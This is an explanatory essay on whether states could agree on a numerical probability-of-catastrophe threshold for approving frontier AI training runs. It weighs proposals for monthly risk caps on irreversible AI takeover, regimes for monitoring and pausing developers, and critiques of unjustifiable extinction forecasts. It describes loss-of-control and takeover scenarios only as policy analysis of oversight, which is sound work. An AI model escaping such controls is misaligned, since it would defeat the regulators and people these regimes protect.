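# Could states agree on a probability of AI catastrophe that no one can measure?

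## What a numerical condition for approving AI training would require

The most capable AI models come from a small number of very large training runs, and some proposals for governing AI would require international permission for such a run. A few of these proposals use a numerical criterion, which allows a run if the estimated probability that it causes a catastrophe is below an agreed figure. The approving body that would apply this criterion does not yet exist.

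Suppose an international body's rule is to approve AI training only if the probability of catastrophe is below one in a thousand. A company applies to start a frontier training run, meaning one at or beyond the level of the best existing models. After studying the same plan, State A puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a million and State B puts it at one in ten. The body must approve the run if A is right and refuse it if B is right, but the rule gives no way to choose between them. A gap this large, a factor of 100,000, is extreme, but published expert estimates do differ by factors of hundreds or more. Since no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, nobody can check either state's figure against a record.

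### Five things the rule has to fix

A and B may be closer than they seem, because "below one in a thousand" is not yet a usable rule. The parties still have to specify the event, the period, the unit, the number and whose estimate counts.

A numerical condition would have to define the event it covers. "Catastrophe" can mean human extinction, the death of a tenth of humanity, or a permanent loss of human control over AI, and the same expert may well give a different probability for each. If A's experts had extinction in mind and B's had loss of control, the two governments might hardly disagree. The rule also has to say when a harm counts as caused by the model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, draw on the practice of other industries and propose as a minimum the "but-for" test from law, under which a harm counts only if it would not have occurred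 without the model. For dangers that exist anyway, such as cyberattacks, they would usually count only the increase that AI causes. The rule must then specify the baseline for measuring that increase. If the baseline is a world in which competitors release equally dangerous systems, each developer can call its own contribution small, and all of them can behave recklessly because they expect the others to. State A may have reached one in a million by assuming that a rival would carry out the run in any case.

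The limit should also depend on how many dangers it covers. American regulators of rocket launches used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure). They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. A limit that covers only engineered pandemics should therefore be stricter than one that covers every way AI could cause a catastrophe.

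The period is the time within which harm must occur to count. Koessler and colleagues note that twelve months would suit the business cycle, but that a group using a model to develop a biological weapon might need several years, so its attack would fall outside the rule. A longer period covers more harm but makes the risk harder to assess. Choosing a period is especially hard for a training run, because the run ends after some months but the finished model can be copied, stolen and modified for years afterwards.

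States would also have to agree on the unit of activity to which the probability applies. Aviation authorities set limits per flight-hour and nuclear authorities per reactor-year. For AI, the limit could apply to each training run, to each company, or to all AI development in a year. Suppose that ten companies each make three runs a year, and that every run carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 percent, in one year, and 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 percent, in ten. If "one in a thousand" instead applies to all AI development in a year, the ten-year figure is about 1 percent, and each of the thirty annual runs can carry a risk of only about one in 30,000 if the risk is divided equally. If an agreement left the unit unspecified, two states could sign it while accepting annual risks that differ by a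 factor of about thirty.

Other industries share no single risk limit that could be copied for AI. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation rule under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For accidents that kill a thousand people, limits range from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year, depending on the industry and the country. Regulators have mostly adopted figures already used elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because its benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry.

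The states would also have to agree on whose estimate counts. They could use the developer's, its home state's, one from a panel that the approving body appoints, or some combination. None of these choices is neutral. A company that needs a low figure to proceed has a reason to produce one, as does a government whose companies are ahead, while a government whose companies are behind has a reason to find the risk high. No party has all the relevant information either, since companies know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments have the intelligence about hostile groups and weak points in society. Averaging the estimates does not avoid the problem. The plain average of one in a million and State B's one in ten is about one in twenty, so State B's estimate would effectively decide the matter.

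### What kind of probability this is

Suppose A and B have settled all of this, and A still puts the probability at one in a million while B puts it at one in ten. What do they disagree about?

People use "probability" in two senses. One is a frequency, the share of cases in which something happens in a long series of similar cases. An insurer who puts the chance of a house fire at one in three thousand has counted houses and fires. The other is a degree of belief, which is how confident someone is, given what they know, on a scale from 0 to 1. Philosophers often explain this with bets. A person whose degree of belief is one in ten should regard odds of nine to one against as fair. This test is awkward for AI catastrophe because some catastrophes would leave nobody to collect. Degrees of belief have to be consistent with each other and change in a regular way as evidence comes in. But those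 requirements don't fix where a person starts, so two careful people can meet all of them and hold figures as far apart as A's and B's.

Only degrees of belief are available for AI catastrophe, because the record of past training runs cannot establish a frequency. Suppose that *n* runs have ended without catastrophe and that each carried the same independent probability *p*. The chance of that record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians commonly take this as the highest plausible value of *p* given the record. Showing from the record alone that *p* is below one in a thousand would therefore require about 3,000 runs without catastrophe, and supporting State A's figure would require about three million. There have been nowhere near 3,000 frontier runs, and they are not repetitions of the same trial, since each produces a model at least about as capable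 as the best before it. If the catastrophe is extinction, the record has a more basic flaw, because anyone alive to consult it will find no catastrophe.

A clean record, meaning a series of training runs without catastrophe, would help a little in choosing between A and B. A clean run is almost certain if A is right and has a probability of nine in ten if B is right, so one clean run favours A's figure by a factor of only 1.1. After 44 clean runs the factor would be about a hundred, and B's figure would be hard to defend if the runs were alike. B would reply that they were not, and that a safe history with weaker models shows little about a stronger one. A more basic objection is that the world would have to carry out the runs to gather this evidence, when the rule was supposed to decide whether to carry them out.

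Koessler and colleagues observe that, without frequencies, estimates of AI risk have to rest mostly on modelling and expert judgment, both of which they consider less reliable than data from past incidents. Degrees of belief are still not arbitrary, since some forecasters have good records on other questions, and experts can explain their reasons and change their minds. But state B cannot show state A a count of incidents that A would have to accept.

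States can also disagree about how much risk is tolerable, even if they agree on its probability. A and B might both put the probability at one in ten thousand, and A might accept this for the sake of new medicines and economic growth while B refused. They would then disagree about how to weigh harm against benefit, what to spend on reducing the risk, and how cautious to be when the estimates are shaky. Governments regularly bargain over such questions of value, and a treaty can record the result as a number. Bargaining is less suited to disagreements about probability, the kind at issue here, because a compromise between two estimates isn't necessarily closer to the truth. In a real negotiation, though, the two kinds of disagreement would be hard to separate, because a government that wants the benefits can defend its position more comfortably by reporting a low probability than by announcing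 a high tolerance for catastrophe.

### Thresholds and safety cases

Under a numerical condition, training would be approved only if it stayed within a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Most existing AI safety policies use other criteria. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as give real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, and usually comes with a list of safeguards that the developer must then have in place. Testers can examine a capability directly, but the resulting harm also depends on who gains access to the model and how well society has prepared. Compute thresholds are based on the amount of calculation used in training, which is an even less direct indicator of harm. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Koessler and colleagues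 would use compute as a first filter and capabilities as the main trigger for action. They consider risk thresholds the ideal standard in principle, but think current risk estimates are too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A safety case, by contrast, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it may or may not include a probability.

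### Where governments stand in late 2026

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries, including the United States, and a representative of the European Union planned to identify the thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI would be severe without countermeasures. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds, but the statement's own wording is looser. Its list of possible criteria includes capabilities, safeguards and the setting in which a model operates, but not probability. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreements, according to MLex (2024), a regulatory news service.

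More than two years later, the language had moved towards capabilities. In September 2026, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Such an institution would come fairly close to an approving body, though convening states is a much weaker power than refusing approval. The same month, President Trump brought together several top executives, who signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

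The Paris Call followed on 9 November 2026, and the Government of the Netherlands published it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and published results. Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting down a model, including during training. The text sets no common risk limit. The next day, the Dutch government listed nine heads of state and government as signatories, none from the United States or China. By 23 November there were 18, by President Macron's count, reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French group CeSIA complained the call was too weak.

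Also on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. He asked states to develop it within a year and give it credible, independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His outline includes shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. A day later he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such a framework could include a numerical criterion, but neither article mentions one, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

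The Seoul statement, the September call and the Paris Call don't specify a probability, though some government may have adopted one for its own use. That government would still face the problem described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The EU's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul all recommend that frontier developers assess the gravest risks, but largely leave open how. The code of practice under the EU act calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is. Until there is one, two honest assessors could apply the same limit to the same training run and disagree about whether the run exceeds it.

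Supporters of a numerical criterion would approve training only if the estimated probability of catastrophe is below an agreed limit, even if the estimate is rough. Opponents would keep such probabilities out of state decisions, because there is no evidence that would oblige a government to accept an estimate it doubts. Others would have the approving body rely on qualitative judgment and on signs that inspectors can observe, such as dangerous capabilities that a model shows in tests.

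## The case for making a number the condition

Supporters of a numerical criterion point out that anyone who allows a frontier training run accepts some chance of catastrophe, whether or not they write it down. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model and thereby accepts a 0.01 percent increase in the risk that somebody uses it to acquire a biological weapon. Even if the company never states that figure, it has acted as though the figure were small enough. If a rule required the company to state its figure, outsiders could at least dispute it.

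Companies mostly don't say what probability of catastrophe they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, found that none expressed tolerable risk as a combination of probability and severity or documented how the company had chosen its tolerance. xAI named a severity for misuse (more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage) but set no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind referred to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining the terms. A government reading these policies can't tell whether a company would go ahead at a risk of one in a hundred or stop at one in a million. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that developers can put forward speculative thresholds of their own because society has not accepted any level of AI risk. A developer could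 also put forward a speculative probability, so making a number the condition only works if someone else sets the limit and checks the estimate.

A stated number also lets people see the value judgment. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers refuse at once because they know the gain and the risk. Had the driver said only that the jump was reasonably safe, they would have had to trust that his idea of "reasonably" matched theirs. Many AI policies use similarly vague terms. Jackson and colleagues cite "meaningful uplift", the usual phrase for a model that gives real help with a biological weapon, which they think identifies the right danger but is too vague for regulators to enforce consistently.

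Probabilities would also let regulators compare different dangers on the same scale. Nobody can say whether a threshold for skill in biology is stricter than one for skill in hacking. But if one safeguard halves a one-in-a-thousand risk, and another, at the same cost, halves a one-in-100,000 risk of equal harm, the first reduces expected harm by a hundred times as much. Koessler and colleagues count using safety resources consistently among the advantages of risk thresholds. They add that a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself to accept more risk once it has a model to sell, and that it avoids locking in safety measures that may prove premature.

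Finally, making approval depend on a number puts the burden of proof on developers. They have to show that their risk is low enough, and a developer with no credible estimate gets no approval. If the rule is instead a list of dangerous capabilities, regulators carry more of the burden because they have to think of each danger before they can test for it.

### From one in a billion to one in a hundred

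Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, derives his limit from nuclear power. In the press article *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he supposes that one in ten million per year is an acceptable chance of a meltdown and concludes that an acceptable chance of human extinction must lie between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform's summary of a December 2025 podcast interview with him gives the looser end of that range, one in 100 million per year. Russell also told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, so extinction would have one limit among several.

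Russell's result depends heavily on the nuclear figure he starts from. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) cites an American standard that the probability of damage to a reactor's core should be below one in ten thousand per year, which is a thousand times looser than Russell's figure for a meltdown. Applying his reasoning to that standard would give a limit for extinction of between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Even this looser limit would probably stop frontier development for now. Russell says that present AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a risk of about one in a thousand per year, and the article quotes heads of AI companies who put the risk at 10 to 25 percent, with no period given.

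*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives an example of a much higher limit, a cap of less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month. The proposal is for American law, though the group says its international version would be broadly similar. The cap would cover everything a company does in the month, whereas the numerical criterion discussed so far would cover a single training run. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as an employee. Each would estimate the risk for a coming period, because nobody can learn from an irreversible failure. The government would then take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company.

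The AI Futures Project prefers a condition based on the probability of catastrophe to direct limits on computing, because a company could then move faster by becoming safer. For instance, companies would have a reason to agree on algorithms that were ten times less efficient but less dangerous, whereas under a limit on computing that choice would not let them move faster.

The 1 percent figure is based on what the group thinks the United States could achieve while staying ahead of China. In its worked example, going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Regulation cuts that chance to about 40 percent, or roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. This calculation assumes the period still lasts 18 months (1 − 0.99⁵⁴ is about 42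 percent), but regulation is supposed to slow development. If the period stretched to 30 months, three companies at the cap would reach a combined risk of about 60 percent.

Small monthly risks add up over a year. A company that runs a 1 percent risk every month has a yearly risk of 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent. Five such companies, if their risks are independent, have a combined yearly risk of 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 percent. If all five would fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in a shared training method, the total would be closer to 11 percent. Either way, a cap on each company's risk sets no fixed limit on the risk to the world, which can rise whenever another company reaches the frontier.

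American aviation has a far stricter limit than 1 percent a month. It allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites as an example of a risk acceptance criterion. At that limit, an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year would have a three-in-a-million chance of a catastrophic failure in the year. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times the aviation limit, for an event that could end in human extinction. The AI Futures Project also compares its threshold with aviation's and concedes that its own is, in one sense, enormously high. It adds that even 1 percent might be extremely difficult to reach, because AI would be changing so fast.

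Russell and the AI Futures Project both want a numerical limit on risk, but their yearly limits differ by a factor of at least ten million. Much of that gap comes from the questions they ask, not from how dangerous they think AI is. Russell asks what risk the public should accept, while the AI Futures Project asks how low a government could get the risk in a race. An approving body would have to choose between those questions before it argued about any estimate.

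### Tegmark and the Compton figure

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, argued in 2025 that companies building superintelligence must calculate the probability of losing control of it, PC Gamer reported. Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, wants several companies to agree on the method. He hopes their agreement would create political pressure to comply.

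Tegmark calls this probability the Compton constant. Engels, Tegmark and colleagues define it for a single attempt to keep control of a superintelligent system, then consider repeated attempts. The chance of still being in control shrinks with every attempt, so they derive a half-life, the time it takes for that chance to fall to one half. With one attempt a month and a 1 percent chance of failure each time, the half-life is 69 months. If five companies each make one attempt a month at the same risk, it is about 14 months.

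The name comes from a story about the first atomic bomb. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. According to an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton decided that work should continue only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million, and the scientists' estimate met that condition. If true, the story would be a striking precedent for a numerical criterion.

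The story is probably not true. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, rejected the figure in a letter quoted in Discover Magazine's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, wonders how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The number has also changed in the retelling. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, while Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give it as three in 100,000, which is ninety times as high.

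The physicists actually argued from how far a bomb would fall short of igniting the air or water around it. Bethe (1946) explained that the air or water would reach about a million degrees, against some twenty million at the centre of an ordinary star, and that even in stars the most important reactions would take several million years to use up the carbon. Even when he allowed for the most unfavourable effect the theory permitted, the result fell short of a chain reaction by many powers of ten. His argument supports Tegmark's demand that people calculate before they act, but he gave no probability, so it lends little support to asking for a percentage. Bethe could show that ignition was impossible because he had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions, but AI developers have no comparable theory of how a system escapes control.

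### What a monthly ceiling can guarantee

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out what a monthly cap on risk would require of safety research. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's worked example to ask whether a regulator could promise both that the risk will never exceed the cap and that no advance in capability will arrive more than twelve months late. The limit is twelve months because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

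The model uses a hazard rate, which here is the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control, given that it has not happened yet. If the monthly hazards total *H* over a period, the probability of catastrophe in that period is 1 − e⁻ᴴ, so a 75 percent chance corresponds to a total of about 1.39. Some of the hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. The rest comes from training a stronger model and depends on how far capability advances, however slowly the company goes. In the simplest case, delay alone therefore raises the probability of catastrophe, because the company takes the same training steps but spends longer using dangerous models.

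Delay helps if safety research makes progress in the meantime. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock, *S*, that shrinks both kinds of hazard:

hazard = (danger of the current model + danger per step × speed) × e⁻ˢ

Each addition of about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard of every later model. The productivity of safety research is the amount that a month of research adds to *S*, and nobody has measured it. Gan picks the value that would reproduce the AI Futures Project's fall from 75 to 40 percent. At this fitted value, a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The regulator has to commit to a rule without knowing how far the true value lies below the fitted one.

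The ceiling in Gan's scenario is a hazard of 0.049 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the hazard from using the final model alone would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. At the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety research, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. Development can last 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, the halvings take longer than 30 months, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the limit on delay.

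A real policy needs somewhat more than that minimum, since the company also has to develop its models. Gan proposes that the company spend the first year on safety research alone, then follow its original development path a year late. Computing power will have quadrupled by then, so development will take an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. This keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. At that threshold, the probability of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. At the fitted value, it is 2 percent. Customers receive nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years' services. A regulator confident of the fitted value could choose a version that reduces this loss to 4.1 percent but leaves the risk at 8 percent.

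These results are encouraging for supporters of a cap, but they depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments and on the assumption that what researchers learn from early models still protects against later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as models advanced, the policy would need safety research to be more productive than the fitted value implies.

Staying within Gan's ceiling does not guarantee a low risk. A company that sat at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than the 75 percent with no regulation. Gan's policies do much better because their hazard stays well below the ceiling most of the time. He notes that a budget for the total hazard would limit the probability directly, which seems a better form for a numerical criterion.

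There is also a reason to prefer an international cap to a national one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that keeps racing. In that scenario, a cap in the leading country lowers that country's own risk but raises the world's, because it slows the leader late in the process, when the rival can catch up with highly capable models of its own.

### Observing the hazard

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan compares the ceiling with five other rules for slowing a frontier company and lists what someone would have to observe to enforce each.

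| Rule | What the company must do | What someone must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research | How the company classifies its computing; its published safety research |
| Pause, all computing for customers | Stop both capability and safety research | That no computing trains or improves models |
| Pause with safety research | Move computing from capability research to safety research | That capability research has stopped and the safety share does safety research |
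| Lag on research models | Use only models from some months earlier for capability research | Which model the researchers use |
| Safety floor | Move computing from customers to safety research | How the company classifies its computing; its published safety research |
| Risk ceiling | Keep the monthly hazard below a limit | The hazard itself, as third parties assess it |

Only the ceiling requires someone to observe the hazard. The other observations can be difficult too, especially telling safety research from capability research, but they concern things that exist in a data centre, and an inspector's mistakes can be corrected. The hazard usually leaves no evidence to inspect, because a company exactly at the ceiling of 1 percent a month would have a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe in any given month, and many companies well above it would usually avoid one too. Gan's simulations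 avoid this difficulty by assuming that the regulator knows the true hazard. In practice the regulator would have an average of assessors' opinions. If they reported 1 percent a month when the truth was 10, the company would fully comply with the ceiling and still have a 72 percent chance of catastrophe within a year.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges much of this. It expects companies to press assessors for low figures, and it warns that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked without anyone being able to prove the bias. Outside assessors already examine frontier companies, but the report the project cites, by the evaluation group METR, gives no quantitative estimates. The AI Futures Project still considers the cap the best regime if governments can carry it out well. It would begin with simpler measures, such as a temporary pause, or a rule that companies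 use at least 70 percent of their computing for customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish.

Supporters of a number can reply that choosing 25 percent also involves a guess about the hazard, but an unstated one. Gan's results partly support them. If safety research achieves nothing, his compute floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with dangerous models. But the ceiling's effect depends more on how safety research works. When Gan tested the rules under ten different assumptions about this, the floors always lowered the probability, by 15 to 71 points, while the ceiling's effect ranged from a 74-point fall to a 24-point rise.

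## The case against using these probabilities in state decisions

If a regulator can never observe the hazard, a limit on it is only as reliable as the assessors' opinions, and some critics conclude that governments should not use such figures at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not act on the present estimates because nobody can justify them. They accept that a unique event can in principle have a probability, and they do not object to academics forecasting AI extinction or to companies using forecasts for their own decisions.

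Prominent researchers keep offering such estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes two figures from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. He has said he would tell governments 10 percent in 20 years, and in April 2024 he put the existential threat above 50 percent without giving a period. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the engineer Gold (2026) complains that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's title take it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events.

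### Past cases, theory and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would accept the number without asking where it came from.

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes some intuition, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. It is harder to choose a class for political events. Forecasters who wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro could compare an exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution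 and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether humans would lose control of it.

Defenders of forecasting reply that governments have to think about events with few precedents anyway. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet every nuclear power has to judge the risk of escalation. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting website Metaculus collectively put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent. By 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, they put it at 70 percent, while press commentators still disagreed about whether Russia would invade. That is a good result, but wars between neighbours have many precedents, and the forecasters learned the outcome within three months.

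A theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No human has seen an asteroid strike large enough to threaten civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to the large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky for long enough to ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the resulting probability because the system is purely physical. For AI, the unknowns include technical progress and how governments respond. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it would need as much as the human brain. That assumption is much shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and the estimate does not cover loss of control. Risk modellers are trying to develop the missing theory by breaking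 a catastrophe into steps.

A reader commenting on the essay raised another difference. Astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk as if humans did nothing, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful. This is a serious problem for estimates of the overall risk from AI, but a less serious one for an approving body that applies the but-for test to a single training run.

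A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory has only judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers", and note that even after months of debate in a 2022 tournament, forecasters' estimates still differed by orders of magnitude. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly stories. In one, an AI cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and accidentally wipes out humanity. Good forecasters also allow for the chance that their whole approach is wrong. No model can calculate that chance, so the final figure is a guess even if it started as a model's output.

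Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the guesses are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. Averaging does not remove a bias that most of the group shares. Narayanan and Kapoor find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and set them aside. That is hard to defend when developers, who have an obvious reason to underestimate the risk, would supply some of the estimates.

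Defenders of forecasting point out that even figures based on judgment can make a disagreement more precise. Suppose State A, which puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a million, sees a 1 percent chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down a national power grid, while State B, which puts it at one in ten, sees an 80 percent chance. The two states now disagree about something they can check, since everyone would notice such an attack. But an attack would not lead them to the same decision. If A's figures are consistent, its estimate of catastrophe after an attack can be at most one in 10,000 (one in a million divided by 1 percent), and B's can be at most one in eight. If the highest acceptable probability were one in a thousand, A would still approve the training run and B would still refuse it.

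### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Forecasters who cannot explain a number might still ask for trust because their earlier forecasts were accurate. Tournaments measure accuracy with scoring rules, which compare each forecast with what happened. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the best possible score is zero and worse scores are negative. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

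| Forecast | Log score if the event happens | Log score if it does not | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 1 percent | −4.61 | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| One in a million | −13.8 | −0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.000000000001 |

Under both rules, forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. But when a rare event does not happen, someone who gave it a 1 percent chance scores almost as well as someone who gave it one in a million. A forecaster could overstate the probability of every rare danger by a factor of thousands and still get a better overall score than others by being slightly more accurate on everyday questions.

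Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to work out how large this problem is. Forecasters F and G forecast two different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G never reports less than 1 percent. F is therefore the better forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each would have to make before F had a 95 percent chance of the better score.

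G's floor affects only one forecast in a hundred, and even there it worsens G's score very little. If ε is the floor, here 0.01, F's average advantage is on the order of ε² (0.0001) under the logarithmic score and ε³ (0.000001) under the Brier score. Luck typically moves a single score by a few tenths. Averaging over *N* forecasts divides the effect of luck by the square root of *N*, so the number of forecasts needed to detect F's advantage grows with the inverse square of that advantage. That number is about 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶, or a trillion, under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare dangers.

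This conclusion is too strong, because much of the luck comes from giving F and G different questions. On the same questions, their scores would be identical whenever the true probability was above 1 percent, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough to tell them apart under either rule. A tester who asked only about events that G puts at 1 percent would need about a thousand. Gross exaggeration would take even fewer forecasts to detect. If someone gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events and the forecasts are right, there is only a 5 percent chance that none of the events happens.

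Still, an approving body would learn little from such tests. If its limit were one in a thousand, it would want to know whether events a forecaster puts at one in a thousand really are that rare. Establishing this takes about 3,000 resolved questions, by the same arithmetic as for training runs without catastrophe. The questions would have to be about events like bank failures or power cuts, and a forecaster could be excellent at predicting those but have no insight into whether a new model will escape control. The lack of comparable cases is a bigger problem here than any defect in the scoring rules.

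Defenders of forecasting would look instead at nearer questions about AI. They say that someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserves less trust when dismissing its dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasting milestones such as benchmark results and economic effects, which come often enough to build a track record. But that record would mostly concern what AI can do, and people who agree about that can still disagree about whether humans will keep control of it.

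Researchers have also tried to avoid the long wait for an answer by rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. This worked about as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid policies. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the method to encourage groupthink about AI extinction, since forecasters with little new evidence can do well by staying near the last published median. The range of estimates could then narrow without anyone having learned anything about the risk.

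### The duty to justify

A government that limits what people may do owes them reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The reasons must be stronger when a policy's burdens are larger or less evenly shared. Their example is a ban on releasing models that anyone can download and modify, which would require some companies to give up a real benefit because of a speculative danger. An official who defended the ban by citing a 10 percent risk would be relying on forecasters who cannot explain that figure.

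This principle concerns a government and its own citizens, so it does not directly apply to a treaty. State A could agree in advance to accept an approving body's estimates even when it doubted them, just as parties to an arbitration accept rulings they dislike. But A's government would still have to explain to its companies and voters why a foreign assessor's guess had stopped a training run.

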